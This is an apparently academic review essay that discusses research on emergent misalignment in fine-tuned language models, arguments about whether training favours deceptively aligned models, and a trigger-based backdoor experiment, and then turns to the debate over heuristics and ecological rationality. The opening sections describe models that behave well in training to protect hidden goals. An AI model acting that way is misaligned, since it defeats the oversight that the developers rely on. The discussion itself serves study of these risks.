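In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close hundreds of test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The researchers reject the idea that the fine-tuned model takes on an evil character. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

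They also found no single direction for misalignment. Removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised the misalignment of a model trained on bad medical advice from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results are good evidence against a wholesale change of character, but they are compatible with an inference tied to a setting, which the results with cues also suggest. Closeness predicts where the bad behaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code becomes hostile there rather than just careless.

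According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a paper by Anna Soligo and colleagues argues that models learn the broad solution because training reaches it more easily than the narrow one. This may be the same explanation in different terms, since the broad solution could be easier to reach because of the model's prior, learned from text, about which traits go together. It would be a rival explanation only if the ease came from something else, such as the architecture.

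The timing of the misalignment is harder to reconcile with the inference. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after about 1,000 examples, but misalignment became detectable only later. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. The imaginary learner with odds of 1 to 10,000 would have reversed its conclusion after eight examples. Real training changes the weights gradually, so some delay is expected, but nobody has shown that the inference predicts a delay this long.

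Some of the reported effects may come from how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that misalignment rates shift substantially when a different model judges the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Wang and colleagues had found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore a misaligned GPT-4o. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but the quick recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

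The controls support the conclusion that what the training answers imply about the assistant affects how far the behaviour spreads, at least in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They don't show that the clustering of traits in human text is the reason. To test that directly, researchers would have to change the text a model first learns from, for instance by removing the pages about villains. Vetter and colleagues say this was beyond their computing budget.

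### From simple functions to simple goals

Some researchers make a broader argument about neural networks' preference for simple functions. They worry that training could select a simple goal that nobody intended over the complicated one that developers want. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how this could happen even if the training data describe the right behaviour perfectly. They compare a simple solution that makes some mistakes with a complex one that makes fewer. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule and has seen n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is roughly

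c × ln n − d × n,

where c is how much more complex the accurate solution is, on a scale that reflects how precisely its weights must be set, and d is the simple solution's extra error per example. If c is 50 and d is 0.01, the learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 54,500 examples. Human values have many exceptions, so c might be large, and situations that reveal the difference might be rare, which would make d small.

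The formula describes an ideal learner, but networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks did move from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training. However, the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one had memorized its tasks. The experiment therefore supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't suggest that simpler solutions are usually worse.

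Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to deceptive alignment in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so will protect a goal of its own. Hubinger compares it with two models that would behave just as well, one containing a full description of human values, which is long, and the other a pointer to whatever its developers want, which has to be exact. The deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including one with a very short description, and can work out how to behave in training by reasoning. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour it. Hubinger acknowledges that a preference for fast computation would count against it, because the extra reasoning takes time.

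In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), a forum writer called DavidW replies that the order in which models learn makes deception unlikely. A model has no reason to deceive until it has long-term goals and understands that it is in training. Language models learn what people mean by being helpful and ethical from ordinary text, well before that point. Fine-tuning can then direct them toward this goal, and DavidW argues that a model that already has it has no reason to deceive. This is persuasive for models that learn mainly from text and then from human feedback. It is weaker for models that go through long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, because they could form long-term goals while the feedback still rewards something slightly different from what developers want.

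In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to the counting in such arguments because simply counting the functions that fit a network's training data would wrongly predict that networks never generalize. A defender can answer that Hubinger's argument already gives more weight to simple models. The argument then depends on which goals are simple for a particular network, and a goal that is short in English may not be simple for the network. A network trained on billions of pages about helpful people may need very little change to act like one. The fine-tuning results suggest that a small change can also make a network act like a hostile character.

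Those results are still far from deceptive alignment. The fine-tuned models gave hostile answers to anyone who asked a suitable question, whereas a deceptively aligned model would try to pass the test. Conditional misalignment is closer because standard tests can miss it, but a learned link between a cue and a behaviour can produce it without any plan to deceive. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger. The behaviour could survive later safety training, but the claim that ordinary training would favour a deceptive goal still rests on argument.

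## Is a misfiring bias an error? The dispute over ecological rationality

A gambler who expects a streak at the roulette table is using an assumption that works well when foraging for berries. Whether this is irrational depends on what rationality means, which psychologists have debated for decades. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded the heuristics-and-biases programme in the 1970s. Its members compare people's judgments with the rules of logic and probability and treat departures as errors. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and others began the ecological-rationality programme in the 1990s. They judge a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the available information, by how well it works where people use it.

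In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) argues that probability theory is authoritative only in "small worlds" such as roulette, where people know every possible outcome and consequence in advance. A company launching a new product is in a large world, because nobody can list everything that might happen. In a large world, a heuristic may predict better than a method that weighs all the evidence. Gigerenzer concludes that no single method is best for every problem, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems.

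### Why a biased rule can predict better

The statistical case for heuristics rests on a standard formula for the average squared error of a forecast:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose a chain of 50 greengrocers wants to forecast next Saturday's melon sales at one shop. The shop sells 50 melons on an average Saturday, and the average across the chain is 46, but the manager doesn't know either figure exactly. Sales at every shop vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 10, so noise adds 100 (10²) to the expected squared error of any forecast.

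The manager could use the average of the shop's own past sales. This average is unbiased but depends heavily on which weeks are on record. With n Saturdays, its variance is 100/n. The average for all 50 shops has a fiftieth of that variance because it uses 50 times as much data, but it is four melons too low on average, so its squared bias is 16.

| Saturdays on record | Forecast | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Average squared error |
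|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shop's own average | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 4 | Chain average | 16 | 0.5 | 100 | 116.5 |
| 4 | Halfway between the two | 4 | 6.6 | 100 | 110.6 |
| 25 | Shop's own average | 0 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| 25 | Chain average | 16 | 0.1 | 100 | 116.1 |
| 25 | Halfway between the two | 4 | 1.1 | 100 | 105.1 |

The chain average is a better forecast than the shop's own sales until the shop has seven Saturdays on record. With four Saturdays, though, a forecast halfway between the two beats both. The shop's own sales are therefore useful even when the record is short, and comparing only those two forecasts overstates the case for ignoring them.

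Sometimes a heuristic adds no bias. The take-the-best heuristic compares two options on the most informative cue and moves to the next cue only if the options tie. Suppose someone has to guess which of two cities is larger, and the ideal weights are 8 for being a capital, 4 for having an airport, 2 for a university and 1 for a football team. If only one city is a capital, the other cues can't change the answer, because 4 + 2 + 1 is less than 8. Take-the-best then gives the same answer as the ideal weighted sum without estimating the weights.

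Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, report that this condition and two similar ones are very common in a collection of 51 real datasets. In the median dataset, a heuristic of this kind did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases.

### Equal shares against optimized portfolios

The best-known comparison between a heuristic and a complex method comes from investing. The heuristic, the 1/N rule, divides money equally among the N available assets. The main alternative, mean-variance optimization, looks for the best balance between a portfolio's average return and its variability. It requires estimates of each asset's average return, how much that return varies and how it moves with the return of every other asset, which comes to 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule estimates nothing, so its portfolio weights have no variance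 from one data sample to another, although they are almost certainly not ideal.

In *Optimal versus naive diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the rule of dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets, using returns that were not used to fit the models. None of the models was consistently better than the rule on return relative to risk, on the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio, or on the amount of trading required. For American stocks, they calculated that mean-variance optimization and its extensions would need around 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

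Gigerenzer has popularized the second figure as "about five hundred years", but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the academic record is messier than that. The figure would be half as large with 25 assets. And finding that no model was consistently better than equal shares is weaker than finding that equal shares beat every model.

Other researchers have since proposed optimizing rules that beat splitting money equally in their own tests. In Chinese data, optimization had a clear advantage when there were many stocks to choose from, but trading costs almost wiped out the profit, except in versions that ruled out betting on falling prices. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li tested 13 of the proposed rules on 6,000 datasets sampled from American stocks. They did significantly better than an equal split in no more than 10% of the datasets, and most did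 worse overall. Their earlier successes may have depended on which datasets the researchers chose.

The contest supports the claim that ignoring data can be wise when estimates are poor. The Chinese results suggest that the winner depends on the market, as the ecological view predicts. If so, however, equal shares aren't a good rule for every investor.

### Environments that people build to exploit shortcuts

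The psychologist Keith Stanovich objects that mental shortcuts have become unreliable in much of the modern world. In *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, a 2021 book review in Quillette, he calls an environment benign if it offers useful cues and nobody in it exploits the people who rely on them. An environment is hostile if the cues are missing or misleading, or if others arrange them for their own advantage. His examples include the advertising industry and shops that sell extended warranties on cheap electronics. In such environments, people need to override their quick responses with slower reasoning. Stanovich thinks life is becoming more like laboratory puzzles with tempting wrong answers, even though those puzzles may seem artificial.

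*Can evolution get us off the hook?* (Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, 2014) describes how advertisers can make a useful cue less reliable. When people recognize only one of two things, they tend to assume that it is the bigger or better one. This works for the populations of cities, because people hear more about large cities. But companies can buy recognition without improving their products, and the more recognition they buy, the less reliable a familiar name is as a sign of quality.

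Stanovich uses the term "hostile" both for environments that happen to suit people badly and for those designed to exploit them. An insurer's claims system may take no account of a customer's personal story simply because its rules don't provide for one. A shop that profits from overpriced warranties, by contrast, can change its sales pitch once customers learn to refuse.

In one of his replies, Gigerenzer questions whether breaking the rules of logic harms people. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could in theory become a "money pump", paying for each exchange and ending up with what they had at the start. With Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer found over 100 studies that reported circular preferences, but no evidence that they had led to such losses. A search of more than a thousand articles on other supposed biases gave the same result. This weakens the claim that inconsistency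 causes losses by itself. It is weaker evidence about hostile environments, because a money pump needs somebody to operate it, and the search may have covered few situations where anyone tried.

Another reply is that people can learn. Gigerenzer taught 1,000 gynaecologists, about 80% of whom did not know how to work out a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram. After an hour's training in more intuitive ways of presenting the numbers, almost all understood. This is good evidence that a poor answer need not reflect a fixed defect of the mind. But it doesn't show how well training would protect people from a salesperson, who, unlike a mammogram, can adapt to what they learn.

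Gigerenzer also warns against blaming customers' biases for companies' conduct. Deutsche Bank's research arm published an article suggesting 17 cognitive biases as causes of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2017, the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion for misleading investors in mortgage securities. If a seller has falsified the cues that buyers rely on, stopping the seller may do more good than retraining the buyers.

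Redesigning an environment to suit people's habits has limits too. Todd and Gigerenzer's example of organ donation relied on the number of potential donors, which rises when donation is the default. But Gigerenzer now points to a comparison of 35 countries in which those with this default had no higher rate of actual donations.

### Does evolution excuse a mistake?

Boudry and colleagues accept that natural selection may have favoured a bias, but deny that this makes the person who has it rational. They call that inference a "locus shift" because it transfers credit for a good design from evolution to the individual.

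A useful behaviour can rest on an irrational belief. Most people who fasten a seat belt think that a crash is very unlikely but would be bad enough to make the belt worthwhile. Someone who irrationally believed that every journey would end in a crash would fasten it too, and the belt would be just as useful. Evolution could similarly favour superstition if missing a real danger did more harm than fearing an imaginary one, even though the superstitious beliefs would be false.

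Boudry and colleagues' main example is the gambler's fallacy. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that expecting a change is rarely a fallacy in a world without casinos, since sunshine really can be due after days of rain. Boudry and colleagues reply that casinos do exist, so it is still a fallacy. They would forgive someone who expected a pattern from an unfamiliar device, but an experienced gambler has the evidence to know better, and many gamblers resist the pull of a pattern. They also listed the hot hand as a fallacy, but the corrected basketball figures have since undermined that claim.

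The two sides may disagree less about roulette than they seem to. Boudry and colleagues mainly ask whether beliefs are accurate, whereas Gigerenzer asks whether a rule works. But Gigerenzer's scheme treats roulette as a small world where probability theory applies. And ecological rationality, as its supporters define it, depends on where someone uses a rule. The environment where the rule evolved may explain why the gambler has it, but doesn't make it ecologically rational in roulette.

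Gigerenzer disagrees with Boudry and colleagues about rules that work without their users knowing why. A fielder catches a ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, but few fielders realize they do this. Gigerenzer considers the heuristic rational because it succeeds in its environment. Boudry and colleagues think neither "rational" nor "irrational" applies, because the fielder hasn't reasoned about anything. They add that it would be strange to call a calculator rational for giving correct answers. On that view, an image classifier that relies on a shortcut isn't irrational either, though its developers may be at fault if they had reason to expect it to fail.

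Boudry and colleagues think the programme is right when it shows that people understood a question differently from the experimenter. In a famous problem, people read that Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most then say it is more probable that she is "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than "a bank teller". That is wrong if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But "probable" can also mean plausible, and the description of Linda would be pointless if the experimenter wanted only the mathematical answer. When researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, the error largely disappears, though it still appears in some experiments. According to this defence, which doesn't appeal to evolution, many people never made the mistake.

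### How would anyone find the right rules?

Much of the ecological argument assumes that evolution and learning have given people heuristics that mostly fit their surroundings. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, question whether this is likely. They model a mind as a toolbox of simple rules, plus another simple rule that chooses among them. An environment is a list of situations, each with certain events present and certain actions that would be good enough. The toolbox's score is

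ecological rationality = situations it handles well enough / all situations.

The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum score. With ten actions and 40 possible events, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. That number alone doesn't make the search hard, because a clever method may rule out most toolboxes at once, but Rich and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard. If some method could always solve it in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the environment's size, such methods would also exist for a huge class of other problems, including many for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

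The search for a good toolbox of heuristics remains hard even when one certainly exists, and even when the mind already has a good toolbox and the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. A small change in the environment may require a complete reorganization of the toolbox, so a process that makes small improvements one at a time can get stuck far from a good solution. Gigerenzer and colleagues had argued against classical rationality on similar grounds, saying that a realistic theory of the mind can't require impossible calculations. Rich and colleagues show that acquiring heuristics faces the same difficulty, even if using them is easy.

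NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the environments that people live in may be much easier. Rich and colleagues agree that this is possible, but say that defenders of the toolbox theory then need to identify what makes those environments easier. The difficulty also depends on the required score. Rich and colleagues find that the problem can be hard even with just two actions, exactly one of which is right in each situation. A creature could still be right at least half the time by always choosing the action that is right more often, so the difficulty must lie in doing better than that.

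Ortmann and Spiliopoulos describe a more practical answer, in which people learn which heuristics to use from how well each has worked before. This may succeed in many environments, though it isn't guaranteed to succeed in all of them. The proof therefore doesn't show that people lack good heuristics, but it does weaken the inference that a bias probably fits its environment because evolution produced it.

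### Networks trained on everyday problems

Researchers can use machine learning to look for well-fitted learners without designing each rule by hand. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, to invent thousands of everyday prediction problems. For one type, it named pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, then supplied plausible values for each pair. The researchers trained a small neural network on these problems by meta-learning, so that it could learn a new one from a few examples. They then froze its weights and gave it tasks from 15 psychology experiments on learning functions, learning categories and choosing between options.

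About 75% of the invented functions were straight lines, most of them rising. The network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, with average errors of 0.53 and 0.93, and had particular trouble with repeating cycles. People show the same preferences. The best evidence that the training problems mattered comes from a comparison with a network of the same kind, which the researchers trained on artificial problems designed by psychologists. The network trained on everyday problems better predicted the curves that people drew through scattered points, with an error of 0.017 compared with 0.026. Its advantage was larger when the curve had to continue beyond the points (0.022 against 0.042).

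The comparison with established psychological models was less one-sided. In one category-learning experiment, the network was the best model for an estimated 43% of people, and an older model was best for 41%. In two experiments on choosing between options, the network was best for 73% and 63% of people.

These results support the idea that people's priors match common patterns in everyday problems, at least as a language model describes them, but they don't show that the description is accurate. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) compared an earlier set of problems invented by a language model with 28 real datasets. The correlation between features was 0.11 in the invented problems, 0.21 in the real ones and zero in the artificial ones. On a measure of how few features matter, the invented problems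 scored 0.38, the real ones 0.45 and the artificial ones 0.32. By both measures, the invented problems were only about halfway from the artificial ones to the real ones. A language model learns from what people write, so its problems may contain people's biases as well as facts about the world. If so, a network trained on them would resemble people even where people are wrong.

Some of the tests went beyond common patterns. In the hardest category task, no simple rule worked and people had to memorize every item. Their error rate was 20%, compared with 2% in the easiest task, and the same task was also the hardest for the network. The theory can therefore predict some failures caused by a poor fit. But none of the experiments included an opponent, or an environment that changed in response to people's choices. Researchers could test whether the theory also predicts failures against an opponent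 by training an adversary against the network, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with their model of human choices, and then trying it on people. If the network has captured people's priors, many of the same tricks should work on both.

### When the environment responds

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple heuristics would fail against competitors who adjust to them, and that catching a liar is a different problem from catching a ball. Hertwig and colleagues answer with a computer tournament that Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Hertwig published in 2020. The tournament matched ten strategies in randomly generated games in which both players moved once, at the same time. The games offered between 2 and 20 actions, the players' interests could conflict or coincide, and up to 80% of the payoffs could be hidden, which made 969 combinations of conditions.

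One of the most successful strategies ignores the opponent's interests. It averages the payoffs of each action, as if the opponent chose at random, and picks the action with the highest average. It did better than the equilibrium strategy on all three of the tournament's measures, including one that matched each strategy with its worst opponent. Equilibrium play is the best reply only to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, and its performance dropped more when payoffs were missing. According to Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, it did about as well as the best heuristic only when the players' interests tended to coincide.

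The tournament shows that a heuristic can do well among competitors, but it doesn't test Sterelny's worry, which was about competitors who respond. Each game lasted one round, so nobody could learn an opponent's rule, and the worst opponent was only the worst of ten fixed strategies. In Foster's version of matching pennies, the expected payoff under the averaging rule is $450 for Top and $150 for the other side, so a player following the rule would choose Top every time. An opponent who knew this could cut that player's winnings to little more than half of what the player would earn in equilibrium.

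In some games, a simple rule is safe even when the opponent knows it. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos cite a proof that, in a certain class of repeated games, no strategy can beat a player who copies the opponent's last move. Rock-paper-scissors is outside that class, because an opponent who has just played rock can expect the copier to play rock next and can respond with paper.

Competition can even create the pattern that a heuristic uses. Hertwig and colleagues explain that large rewards tend to be hard to win because they attract more competitors. People can use this to guess unknown odds:

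chance of winning = cost of playing / (cost of playing + possible gain).

If a ticket costs $1 and could gain $99, the rule puts the chance of winning at 1%. Hertwig and colleagues specify when the pattern should disappear, for example in a new market where competitors have not yet spread out, or when there is enough of something for everyone. The rule also depends on advertised prizes being real, and a fraudster can advertise a gain of $99 and never pay it.

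A low-variance forecast can also be less useful against an opponent who can exploit its bias. Suppose a wholesaler can bet against the greengrocers' forecast for any one shop, and knows that a shop by the station sells 70 melons on an average Saturday. The chain average of 46 has a squared bias of 576 there. A forecast from the shop's own four Saturdays would still have no bias and a variance of 25. It would often be wrong too, but the wholesaler would need the shop's records to tell whether it was too high or too low. The wholesaler doesn't need those records to know that the chain average is too low, and can bet every week that sales will exceed the forecast until the chain changes it.
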